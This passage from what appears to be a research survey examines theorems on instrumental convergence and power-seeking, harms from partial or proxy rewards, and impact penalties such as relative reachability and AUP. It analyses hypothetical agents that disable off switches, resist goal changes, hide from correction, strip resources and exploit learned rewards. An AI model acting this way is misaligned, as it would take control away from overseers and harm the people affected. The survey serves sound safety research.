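The menu contains a copy of the fixed lottery with X and Y exchanged, plus an extra lottery. An agent that prefers X to Y will take the fixed lottery, and an agent that prefers Y to X will take the menu. These preferences are equally likely, so the two choices are too, despite the menu's extra lottery.

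These definitions leave many other pairs of situations unranked. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could work for every distribution of random goals that meets the three conditions. The proof compares two forms of control. With a veto, the agent rules out one outcome, and the others are equally likely. With a boost, it makes one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. If there are ten outcomes, each worth either 0 or 1 to the agent, the best expected values are as follows.

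| The agent's goal | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the veto, while one that is hard to please prefers the boost. We can't tell which choice is more likely without knowing how common each type is. Turner and colleagues' formula can rank every situation only because it starts from a chosen distribution of goals.

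Absolute power is an exception. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would have every lottery available, so no situation could be better for any goal. The ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty is almost as good. Most agents would give up a lot or take large risks to get it, unless they already expected to get most of what they wanted. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may predict a good deal about agents with a real chance of such power, but little in a world of many competing agents, where even the strongest has no realistic chance of it and pursuing power means giving up other desirable things.

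### Whole plans and first steps

Gallow reaches a more sceptical conclusion by modelling random goals differently. Gallow assigns a random degree of desirability to each complete way the world could go, including the agent's own choices. These degrees are independent and have the same average, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it. Given any two actions in a one-off decision, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one.

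With more options or a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases. The first, proved for normally distributed desires, favors actions that leave less to chance. When an action has many possible results, the good and bad ones tend to cancel out, so its expected value is usually close to the average. An action with one certain result can be much better or much worse than average, so it is more likely to be the best of several actions.

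Another bias is towards keeping one's current desires. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and later choose between prizes a and b, or change them so that it will take a. It cares how it gets a prize as well as which one it gets, so there are three possible worlds. Keeping its desires lets it choose between two of them, and changing them leads to the third. If the values of the three worlds come from the same distribution, the agent will keep its desires two times out of three.

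The remaining bias is towards choices that lead to more options. If an agent can take today's prize or wait for one of nine later ones, and all ten have the same distribution of desirability, it has a 90% chance of waiting.

Gallow argues that an agent with random desires is not biased towards survival. In one example, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Playing leads to many more possible plans, so the agent will usually prefer it. In Gallow's model, a world in which the agent dies in the third round is as likely to be highly desirable as one in which it lives.

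Critics can reply that Gallow's result for pairs of actions doesn't settle which first step is best. Suppose an agent can either make a million small changes to the world, or spend one step improving its tools and then make 999,999 changes that are each ten times larger. If we pick one plan of each type, random desires are equally likely to favour either. But for almost every goal, the best plan overall could still begin with improving the tools. Similarly, in the prize example, the agent is as likely to prefer the first prize to the fourth as the reverse, yet it will probably wait.

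The strength of this reply depends on what goals are about. If goals concern where things end up, most will favour better tools, because larger changes can reach more distant end points. If every detail of the agent's history has its own independent value, as in Gallow's model, better tools help only if they lead to more choices, and in this example they don't. Gallow's model suits an agent that might care about anything, including which button it pressed, but it seems less suitable for an agent built to get a job done.

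### Are the rearranged goals real possibilities?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to what people infer from the theorems. The argument that AI might permanently disempower humanity requires agents that would go that far to gain power. Turner and colleagues prove only that most goals favour keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Most people want more money, but they wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

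Thorstad then replaces the dead end with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. In all of these states it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of the options on the left and on the right, so by the theorem most goals favour entering Dreamland.

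We could accept this conclusion, but then designers could remove the danger by giving agents a Dreamland to enter. Or we could say that a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally. Thorstad has more sympathy for this answer but points out that it undermines the original argument. If a large network can be worth no more to an agent than a single state, we can't use the number of states beyond an exit to work out how many goals favour taking it.

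A defender of the theorems could consider only the differences that goals are likely to be about. People are unlikely to reward an agent for counting one sheep instead of another, but they may well reward it for delivering more boxes. This seems reasonable, but the conclusion then rests on a judgement about which differences matter, and that judgement doesn't come from the theorems.

Thorstad's final objection is that an agent acts on the goal it has, not on rearrangements of it. Counting rearrangements would be relevant if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Take someone who helps an old woman across the street when they could rob her. Swapping the values of these outcomes produces a goal that favours robbery, and adding blackmail and murder to the list produces many more goals that favour crime. These extra goals don't make a decent person any more likely to have become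 a criminal. Thorstad thinks that a capable AI system with reasonably good training could be similarly unlikely to end up with harmful values.

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem partly answers this objection, because it rearranges rewards only for states the agent never visited in training. But it assumes that all goals that fit the training are equally likely, which is the kind of assumption Thorstad rejects. To find out how an agent's values extend to new situations, we would have to study how training works.

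In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it means for an action to promote a goal. A common answer is that the action makes success more likely than it would be under some baseline, but Sharadin argues that the usual baselines all fail. For example, if the baseline is doing nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal, even for a job applicant who is certain to get the job as long as they don't contact the committee. Sharadin therefore prefers to compare one action with another, such as waiting with calling the committee.

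On this view, the claim that acquiring vast resources promotes almost any goal is incomplete because it doesn't specify the alternative. Acquiring resources may promote a goal more than sitting idle would, but less than working on the goal directly. In Gallow's example, an agent has to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, so any time it spends gathering resources delays the delivery. This problem affects informal versions of the thesis more than the theorems, which already compare one action or set of outcomes with another.

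### What happens to the agent's other goals

Turner and colleagues also define power-seeking by comparing the available actions, so an agent can "seek power" and still end up with less than it had. With independent, uniform rewards on their map and a discount factor close to 1, the agent's power is about 0.81 at the starting point and 0.67 after it goes right. Going right still counts as seeking power because the other moves would leave the agent with even less. If the agent goes right to pursue goal A, its ability to achieve other goals falls less on average than it would if it went left.

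An agent can still lose all ability to achieve an individual goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, a goal that rewards only the lower left room has an attainable value of 8.1 at the start and 0 after the agent goes right. The attainable value of a goal that rewards only the lower right room rises from 8.1 to 9, because the agent is one step closer.

The tendency to keep options open can also prevent side effects. Turner and colleagues suggest that an agent crossing a room will tend not to break a vase straight away, since a broken vase leaves fewer options. This gives the vase some protection even if the assigned reward doesn't mention it. But this is only a tendency across goals, and it doesn't stop an agent from breaking the vase if its goal makes that worthwhile.

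An agent can transfer power from one goal to another when it is a kind of power that many goals can use. A robot that charges its battery to deliver boxes can use the charge to water the plants instead if its instructions change. But an agent that gains power for goal A usually does so to spend it on A. Gallow's agent can still get any of the later prizes while it waits, but it loses the others once it takes one. Pursuing A may therefore help B if the agent switches goals early and harm B if it switches late.

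An agent can also keep its power but reserve it for one goal. Suppose it gains power to pursue goal A and then, in line with Gallow's bias towards keeping one's desires, prevents anyone from changing its goal. Its attainable value for B may be high, but while it pursues A, it will use its power for B only when that also serves A.

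## What happens to other goals when resources are limited?

An agent that charges a battery or buys a tool uses up electricity or money. Other goals lose nothing if those resources were idle, but if people were using them, those people have less for their own goals. Pursuing one goal can therefore be harmless while there are idle resources and become very harmful once they run out, even if the agent behaves the same way throughout.

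### Housing and gardens

A hypothetical town has ten hectares of land and values both housing and gardens. Its true goal is to maximize ln x + ln y, where x is the hectares of housing and y the hectares of gardens, so each extra hectare of either adds less value than the one before. The town starts with two hectares of each and six empty hectares. An agent then takes charge of the land and is rewarded only for housing.

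| Housing | Gardens | Empty land | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 2.20 |
| 9.58 | 0.42 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.01 |

While there is empty land, the agent's work doubles the true value. After that, every new hectare of housing replaces a hectare of gardens. When only 0.42 hectares of gardens remain, the true value is back at its starting level, and it continues to fall without limit as the gardens disappear.

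The agent won't always build on the empty land first. Its reward gives it no reason to spare the gardens, so if they were slightly easier to build on, it would start there. Replacing gardens with housing can still benefit the town. If the town had started with two hectares of housing and eight of gardens, its value would have risen from 2.77 to 3.22 as the agent moved towards an even split. Any replacement would have set back a goal that depended only on gardens.

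These figures give the town's current value. Its attainable value, the highest it can still reach, can change differently. At the start, attainable value is 3.22, from an even split between housing and gardens. If housing is permanent, the town can no longer reach that split once housing passes five hectares, although its current value is still rising. At eight hectares, attainable value has already dropped to 2.77. If the town could turn housing back into gardens at no cost, attainable value would stay at 3.22 throughout.

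### When a partial reward is sure to do harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general model of this problem. In the model, people want more of each of several attributes of the world, but a shared constraint limits which combinations are possible. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level. The agent's reward increases with some of these attributes and ignores at least one. The agent keeps changing the world until its reward is as close as possible to the maximum.

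If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the reward must be at its lowest level. Otherwise the agent could increase its reward by lowering one of them further and using the freed resources to raise an attribute the reward includes.

This need not be a disaster, because the lowest level may be tolerable. But the main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Whichever attributes the reward includes, true value will eventually fall to any given level or lower, provided that some missing attribute can fall low enough.

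The guarantee holds exactly when, for any value above the lowest levels, the states that satisfy the constraint and are worth at least that much under the true goal form a compact set. Roughly, this means that nobody can keep changing the world in one direction for ever without breaking the constraint or reducing the true goal's value below that level.

Diminishing returns can produce this condition. In the town, a little more land is worth about 1/x per hectare as housing and 1/y as gardens. With eight hectares of housing and two of gardens, moving a little land from gardens to housing loses about four times as much value as it gains. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value it adds per unit of resources. They prove that the condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows, the attributes contribute separately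 to both value and resource use, and the resources needed to increase each attribute by one unit stay above some minimum.

One example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, but they reward only the first two because these are easier to measure. The true value is the sum of all four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. An even split gives a true value of 20. If diversity and well-being both fall to zero, the true value can be at most about 14.1. In the simulation, true value rises at first, levels off and then falls, whichever two attributes the designers reward.

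*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines more closely when maximising a simplified measure does harm. In one example, the true goal is x + y, the reward is x, neither quantity can go below zero, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The agent ends up with about 4.25 of x and no y. If it started with 3 of each, true value falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, true value rises from 4 to 4.25, because y can fall by only 2 while x rises by 2.25. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine whether a particular agent will do harm unless we know how low the neglected attributes can go.

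Neth also points out that the compactness condition excludes any true goal with a limit on how bad things can get. A partial reward can do harm under such goals too, so the condition doesn't cover every harmful case.

A reward that includes every attribute can still lead to a bad outcome if it weighs them badly. Suppose the town's agent maximises 99 ln x + ln y. This reward increases with both housing and gardens, but its maximum is at 9.9 hectares of housing and 0.1 of gardens. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a general result for worlds with bounded attributes. If the true value is η or less in at least one state where no attribute can rise without another falling, then some reward that increases with every attribute will lead a sufficiently powerful optimiser to a true value of η or less. In their restaurant example, an agent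 rewarded for both meals served and customer satisfaction can sacrifice satisfaction completely. Cross and colleagues show that such rewards exist, but not how likely training is to produce one.

### Stopping in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two remedies. One is to make the agent keep every attribute missing from the reward at its current level. In the town, it would then build on the six empty hectares and stop. If the reward values the included attributes as the true goal does when the missing ones are at those levels, any increase in reward also increases true value. This is difficult because the agent has to protect things that nobody has listed.

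The other remedy is to update the reward regularly. If the agent might waste resources, the designers can't guarantee any gain, and their safest choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which reduces the attributes missing from its reward only to increase the ones included. The designers reward the attributes with the highest sensitivity and revise the list as the sensitivities change. In the town, they would change the reward from housing to gardens once the empty land ran out, and the agent would convert land until there were five hectares of each.

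This works only if the agent can turn housing back into gardens, changes the world slowly enough for the designers to react, and doesn't stop them from changing its reward.

With many attributes, neither remedy alone is sure to reach the best possible state. Combining them does in the model, if the true goal has no increasing returns and mixtures of possible states are also possible. At each update, the designers reward only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the agent keeps all the others fixed. But the agent must then meet the demands of both remedies, and each remedy is hard to build.

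### When different plans begin in the same way

Unlike the town's land, many resources can grow. An agent may then spend most of its time increasing them, which keeps them available for other goals. Economists call the results about this tendency turnpike theorems. Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow introduced the name in 1958, comparing the tendency to the use of a toll motorway. Drivers with different destinations will join the same fast road if their journeys are long enough, and leave it only near the end.

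A workshop starts with one machine. In a year, each machine can make one boat, one plough or a fifth of a new machine. The owner wants as many boats as possible after 30 years. With n years left, making only boats yields n boats per machine. Spending one more year on machines and the rest on boats yields 1.2(n − 1), which is higher if n is greater than 6. The best plan is therefore to build machines for 24 years, which gives the workshop about 79.5 machines, and boats for the last six. The workshop will make about 477 boats this way, compared with 30 if it had made only boats from the start.

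An owner who wanted ploughs would do the same for the first 24 years. If the boat workshop's owner switches to ploughs at that point, the workshop can still make 477, whereas it could make only six if it had stood idle for those 24 years. Pursuing boats has therefore greatly increased the attainable value of ploughs compared with doing nothing. Once the workshop starts making boats, however, each year of work reduces the number of ploughs it can still make by about 79.

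Lionel McKenzie's *Turnpike Theory* (1976) sets out the general results. In an economy with many goods, some mix of them can grow faster than any other while keeping its proportions. Under suitable conditions, the best route to a wide range of final mixes stays close to this fastest-growing mix for all but a limited number of periods, and that limit doesn't increase with the length of the plan. Unlike the theorems that count rearranged goals, these results describe the path an optimal plan takes. But they apply only to long plans with resources that can keep growing, so they are of little use for understanding an agent with a short deadline or a town that has run out of land.

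### Where the resources come from

The workshop's new machines need steel and energy, which must come from the surrounding world. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models the world as a set of regions. At each step, the agent allocates resources to the regions, acts in each one and collects the resources its actions produce. It can use resources up, save them or use them to acquire more. Its reward is the sum of the rewards for the regions' final states. The agent is indifferent to a region if every possible final state there gives the same reward.

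An agent that is indifferent to what happens in a region may still extract resources from it. Suppose it can do so without a net loss, using only resources that its plan for the other regions leaves free. If the extracted resources allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them, every optimal plan includes some extraction. If they are no use elsewhere, extraction is optional, since plans with and without it can be equally good.

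An agent that cares a little about the region may still extract resources from it. Suppose the best result elsewhere is worth 100 to the agent without the region's resources and 130 with them. If the difference between the best and worst possible states of the region is worth 20, the agent will still extract some resources, because it gains 30 and can lose at most 20. If that difference is worth 40, the theorem no longer guarantees extraction.

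The theorems guarantee only that the agent takes something, but in an example called the Bit Universe, it can take nearly everything in a region. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit to get one unit of energy or spend a unit to flip one, and it wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions contain enough 0s at the start, it burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about. If it gives some weight to that region, it still leaves at most one 0 there and burns the rest or turns them into 1s. In either case, a goal that needs the original pattern is likely to fail.

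The agent has no incentive to strip a region if extraction uses more resources than it yields, if the agent has no use for what it would gain, or if it values the region's present state highly enough. It will also prefer to trade for resources if that gains it more than taking them. Plentiful resources elsewhere don't alone protect a region, because the agent can use both. Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply this argument to the Earth, where a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules in plants and other living matter.

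The model makes extraction easier than it might be in practice. The agent can act in every region at every step, so working in a poor region never delays work in a rich one. An agent that could act in only some regions at each step would start with the richest and might never reach the others.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that results like these reflect trade-offs in the agent's values more than a general drive for power. An agent that doesn't care about a place will sacrifice it for something it does care about. Thorstad also notes that existing systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements, so the claim that an agent would be indifferent needs its own argument. The theorems still show what follows if an agent is indifferent, and how much it would have to care to behave differently.

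### Paying for the means

Because machines serve many purposes, designers might reward an agent just for acquiring them. In the workshop, such an agent would do exactly what the owner wanted for the first 24 years. But it would keep acquiring machines after that, and after 30 years the owner would have 237 machines and no boats.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly this can turn out in an environment with three states. In the common state, the agent receives no reward and at each step has a small chance, ε, of moving to an intermediate state. The intermediate state gives a reward of −1 per step but leads to the goal state, which gives a large reward, M, and sends the agent back to the common state.

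With M = 20 and ε = 0.02, a full round lasts 52 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.37 per step. Suppose the designers notice that the intermediate state leads to success, so they give a reward of 1 instead of −1 for each step there. Completing rounds now earns 21 every 52 steps, or about 0.40 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

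This mistake can also arise when the reward is learned rather than written by hand. In a common method of reward learning, people compare short clips of behaviour, and the method assumes that they judge only the rewards earned within each clip. But people also prefer clips that end in a promising position. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge this way and compare single steps from the same state, the method can learn attainable value instead of reward. They also report that in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

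The theorem covers only the three-state environment, but in both that environment and the ladder example, the agent can return to the promising position any number of times and can't often repeat the final success. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to reward progress without this effect. The agent receives a bonus for reaching a more promising state and loses it when it leaves that state, so it gets no extra reward for standing on the ladder.

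### Worse than having no agent?

A partial reward nearly always leads to a suboptimal result. For anyone deciding whether to use an agent, it matters more whether the agent would leave them worse off than they would be without it.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares a highly capable agent with a policy chosen without knowledge of the world or what the designers want. An untrained robot, for instance, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but leaves everything people have built intact. A capable agent with a goal unrelated to what the designers want could rearrange the world so thoroughly that little of value remains.

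To do better than a chosen safety threshold, the capable agent needs a reward that contains enough information about the true goal. Let v be the threshold and u a lower level, slightly above what the agent would achieve with an unrelated goal. Let p be the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The information I, measured in bits, must satisfy

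$$I \ge \frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{u} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-u}\right]$$

The part in brackets reflects how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/p is needed because many safe outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so the reward has to specify alternatives.

With v = 0.5, u = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes. That is a small file, so the result is alarming only if the real figures are much more extreme, as Marklund and colleagues think they are. They suggest that a coding agent might need terabytes to specify one outcome, and that there might be millions or billions of outcomes. The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, although an extension allows groups of outcomes with equal value. If an agent could learn broad patterns in what people want from a few examples,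 it might need far less information.

Even a poor reward can be useful if the agent optimises it only weakly. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information the designers can provide, some reward will improve on the uninformed policy if it is optimised weakly enough. Their result requires that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The town's agent shows the same pattern, since it would have done only good if it had stopped when the empty land ran out.

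The same researchers later stopped using an agent with an unrelated goal as their comparison, because this relied on assumptions about what such an agent would achieve. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses two reference points instead. The upper one is the value people can expect if nobody deploys the agent. The lower one is the value of a very simple course of events that has no connection with what people want. The degree of catastrophe is how far the agent's expected performance falls from the upper point towards the lower one.

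In one example, people try to reach a preferred cell on a 48-by-48 grid. The expected value without an agent is about 7.8, where 0 is the value of a course of events unrelated to their preferences. An agent that lowers the expected value to 3.9 therefore takes away half of what people would otherwise have had. About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from their good starting position, and the other 3.7 comes from the progress they would make.

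Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell instead use the starting state as their baseline. By that standard, the town's agent does well if it stops at eight hectares of housing and two of gardens, because value has risen from 1.39 to 2.77. But if the residents would have reached an even split without the agent, value would have been 3.22, so the agent has left them worse off.

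## How can an agent be penalised for changing what else it could achieve?

The town's agent destroyed the gardens because its reward left them out. Designers who noticed in time could have added them, but no designer can list everything worth protecting. Several researchers have therefore looked for a single penalty that would also cover the unlisted things. The agent still pursues its assigned reward, but it loses some of that reward when it changes how well it could achieve other goals.

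Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed a forerunner of these methods. Their agent maximises U = u − μR, where u is its assigned goal, R measures its impact on the world and μ is the weight of the penalty. One suggestion for R was to describe the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalise the agent if switching it on changed the probabilities of the values these variables might take. Another was to take a large set of utility functions and penalise any change in the expected utility of the world under each one. Later methods also use a large set of goals, but they measure how well the agent itself could do if it switched to each one.

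### Three designs

A simple penalty could charge the agent for losing the ability to return to an earlier state. But an agent that has broken one vase can't return anyway, so it would pay nothing more for breaking another ninety-nine. The relative reachability method of Krakovna and colleagues avoids this by considering every state the agent might later need to reach. The reachability of state y from state x is

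$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. This is the attainable value of a goal that gives 1 for arriving at y. The penalty is the average loss of reachability in the current state $s_t$, compared with a baseline state $s'_t$:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s} \max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\ 0\big)$$

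Suppose an agent has to push a box out of its way in a room with 100 possible states. Without discounting, a state counts as 1 if the agent can certainly reach it and 0 if it can't. If pushing the box into a corner puts 60 states out of reach and pushing it sideways puts 10 out of reach, the penalties are 0.6 and 0.1. If the agent couldn't return to its starting state after either push, the simple penalty would be 1 for both.

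Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals, which can be any reward functions the designers supply. For each auxiliary goal $R_i$, the agent learns Q-values, $Q_i(s,a)$, by trial and error while it explores. It then compares each action $a$ with the no-op, ∅:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

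$$\text{Scale}(s) = \sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

Here R is the assigned reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. The following example has two auxiliary goals.

| Auxiliary goal | Q-value of doing nothing | Q-value of the action | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Second | 6 | 8 | +2 |

The penalty is 1 + 2 = 3 and the scale is 4 + 6 = 10. With a weight of 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default, the agent loses 0.67 × 3/10, or about 0.20 of reward. If only decreases counted, it would lose about 0.07. Doing nothing is never penalised, so if the two choices are otherwise equal, the action must earn at least 0.20 more reward to be worthwhile.

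The third design pays a bonus instead of charging a penalty. Krakovna and colleagues assume that the agent will receive another task after the current one, in whatever state it leaves the world. They add to its reward

$$\text{Bonus} = \beta D\,(p_1 V_1 + p_2 V_2 + \dots)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of later task i, $V_i$ is its attainable value from the current state and β is the weight of the bonus. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then, because Krakovna and colleagues treat 1 − γ as the chance that the task ends at any given step.

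This bonus gave the earlier agent a reason to take a diner's food away. Suppose there are two possible later tasks, one that needs the meal uneaten and one that needs it eaten. In a two-state model of this with a discount factor of 0.99, the agent gains by saving the meal unless the second task is at least 100 times as likely as the first.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore add a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. They imagine a second agent that has followed this policy from the start, and they pay out for a later task only when both agents have completed it. If a later task would take the first agent m steps and the second agent n steps, its attainable value becomes

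$$\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(m,\,n)}\right]$$

In the earlier example of the robot and job B, standing still left the job six steps away, with an attainable value of 0.53. A tool reduced this to three steps, but the robot would get no extra bonus because it has to wait for the slower agent. Ending up eight steps away would still lower the value to 0.43. If standing still made the job impossible, its value would be 0 whatever the robot did, so the bonus would give the robot no reason to prevent this.

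In a world without chance events, the new value is the lower of the two agents' attainable values, so no policy can raise it above the baseline's. An agent with no assigned reward therefore does best by following the baseline policy, which meets Krakovna and colleagues' definition of having no incentive to interfere. In such a world, the bonus also creates the same incentives as relative reachability if both use the same baseline.

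Chance events make this harder. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a visitor will knock over a vase. The designers want the agent to leave the vase alone when the visitor is going to break it, and not to break it when the visitor isn't. They would have to compare what happened with what would have happened on that particular occasion if the agent had not acted, and Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do this outside a simulation.

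The three designs differ in what they measure and in the baseline their inventors recommend.

| Design | What it measures | Which changes count | Recommended baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Ability to reach each state | Losses | Doing nothing at this step |
| AUP | Attainable value of auxiliary goals | Gains and losses | Doing nothing at this step |
| Future-task reward | Attainable value of later tasks | Losses | Doing nothing from the start |

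Turner and colleagues later gave a theoretical reason for designs like these. If an agent will learn the true goal only after a delay, its best policy in the meantime balances the reward it can earn now against its ability to pursue a range of plausible goals. In the thesis, Turner shows that a reward function similar in form to AUP's produces such policies, although this requires a lower discount factor than the original problem.

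### Which baseline?

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent can be penalised for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. In a test environment from Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry diner. Once the diner eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the sushi exists, so it can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt before it reaches the diner. The researchers call this behaviour interference.

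If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the diner eats the sushi in both cases and the agent has no reason to interfere. But when the task is to prevent something, this baseline can give the agent a reason to undo its work. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall off a conveyor belt and break. The vase breaks in the baseline, so keeping it intact is penalised at every step after the rescue. At 0.1 per step, the total penalty over 20 steps would be 2 without discounting, which is more than the reward. The agent does better if it rescues the vase, collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Undoing one's own effects like this is called offsetting.

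Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalised once, when it lifts the vase. After that, doing nothing would also leave the vase intact, so the agent has no reason to put it back.

Turner and colleagues link each baseline to an assumption about what keeps the world suited to people's goals. Comparing with the starting state is appropriate if people have already arranged things well. Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted is appropriate if processes already under way will arrange things well. Comparing step by step assumes that people or other processes keep adjusting to what the agent does.

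Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so a step-by-step comparison would not penalise it for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better baseline, but designers would need to know about driving to specify it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add that a baseline in which the agent never acted is no safer if the agent takes over a moving car.

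### Effects that appear only later

A step-by-step comparison can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing would no longer save it, so the agent receives no penalty for breaking it.

A similar problem arises when an agent can disable its off switch. Suppose it has two steps in which to do this before people switch it off, and one auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so waiting hardly changes the value it can attain. With a discount factor of 0.99, Turner and colleagues calculate a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch immediately, whereas comparing that action with shutdown would give a penalty of 100.

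The usual remedy is to simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, once after the action and once after the no-op. This requires a model of the world. Turner and colleagues compare the two simulations at a single later step, so they miss anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues instead take a discounted average over all later steps:

$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k V_x(s_{t+k})$$

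Here $s_{t+k}$ is the state after k steps of doing nothing, and $V_x$ is the attainable value of goal x.

Even a perfect simulation can leave the agent with the wrong incentive. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation predicts this, so the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door. Closing the door doesn't cancel that penalty, and once the door is open, the baseline of doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door. If the baseline were never having acted, closing the door would reduce the penalty.

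Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt are both forms of offsetting, but opening the door was only a means to the task, whereas saving the vase was its purpose. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the baseline that allows offsetting and rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete. The agent would keep earning a reward as long as the rescued vase stayed intact.

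Lindner and colleagues object that this reward might also outweigh harmful consequences of completing the task. Some tasks have no finished state to reward, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to resist shutdown. They regard offsetting as an unsolved problem that needs a new baseline.

### Should gains count as well as losses?

AUP penalises an agent for becoming better at other goals because Turner and colleagues want to stop it from avoiding correction. Suppose that if the agent does nothing, people will switch it off and its attainable values for two auxiliary goals will be 0. If it hides, they will be 4 and 6. The penalty for hiding would be 0 if only losses counted, but 10 before scaling if all changes counted. Counting all changes also penalises the agent for switching itself off when nobody has asked it to.

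Penalising gains also discourages useful improvements. For example, an agent is penalised for charging its battery because this makes many later jobs easier. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalising gains can hinder desirable changes more than penalising losses does. The theory of delayed goals does not support penalising gains either, because an agent waiting to learn the true goal benefits from being able to do more. The case for penalising gains therefore depends on how much the designers worry about an agent that resists correction.

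Lindner and colleagues argue that no rule of this kind can fully replace judging which effects are good, because a large change can be harmful, neutral or beneficial.

### Scale and weight

The units of a reward function are arbitrary, so AUP divides the penalty by a scale. If the designers multiplied both auxiliary rewards in the example by ten, the penalty would be 30 and the scale 100, and the agent would still lose 0.20. But adding a constant to each auxiliary reward can change the result, even though it doesn't change which policies are best for those goals. If the constants raised all four Q-values by 10, the penalty would still be 3 but the scale would be 30, so the agent would lose only 0.07. Turner and colleagues also offer a different scale, the penalty for some mild action, and prove that with it, neither multiplying the auxiliary rewards nor adding a constant changes the scaled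 penalty.

The designers still have to choose the penalty's weight, λ. In Turner and colleagues' test environments, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so the agent can achieve nothing more for any auxiliary goal. The penalty before weighting then equals the whole scale, so the agent's net reward is 1 − λ. This is 0.33 at the default weight, but if λ is above 1, the agent does better by never reaching the goal.

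Turner and colleagues suggest that designers could start with a high weight on the penalty and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein had considered the same procedure and warned that the agent might go straight from doing nothing to doing harm.

| Plan | Assigned reward | Scaled penalty before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
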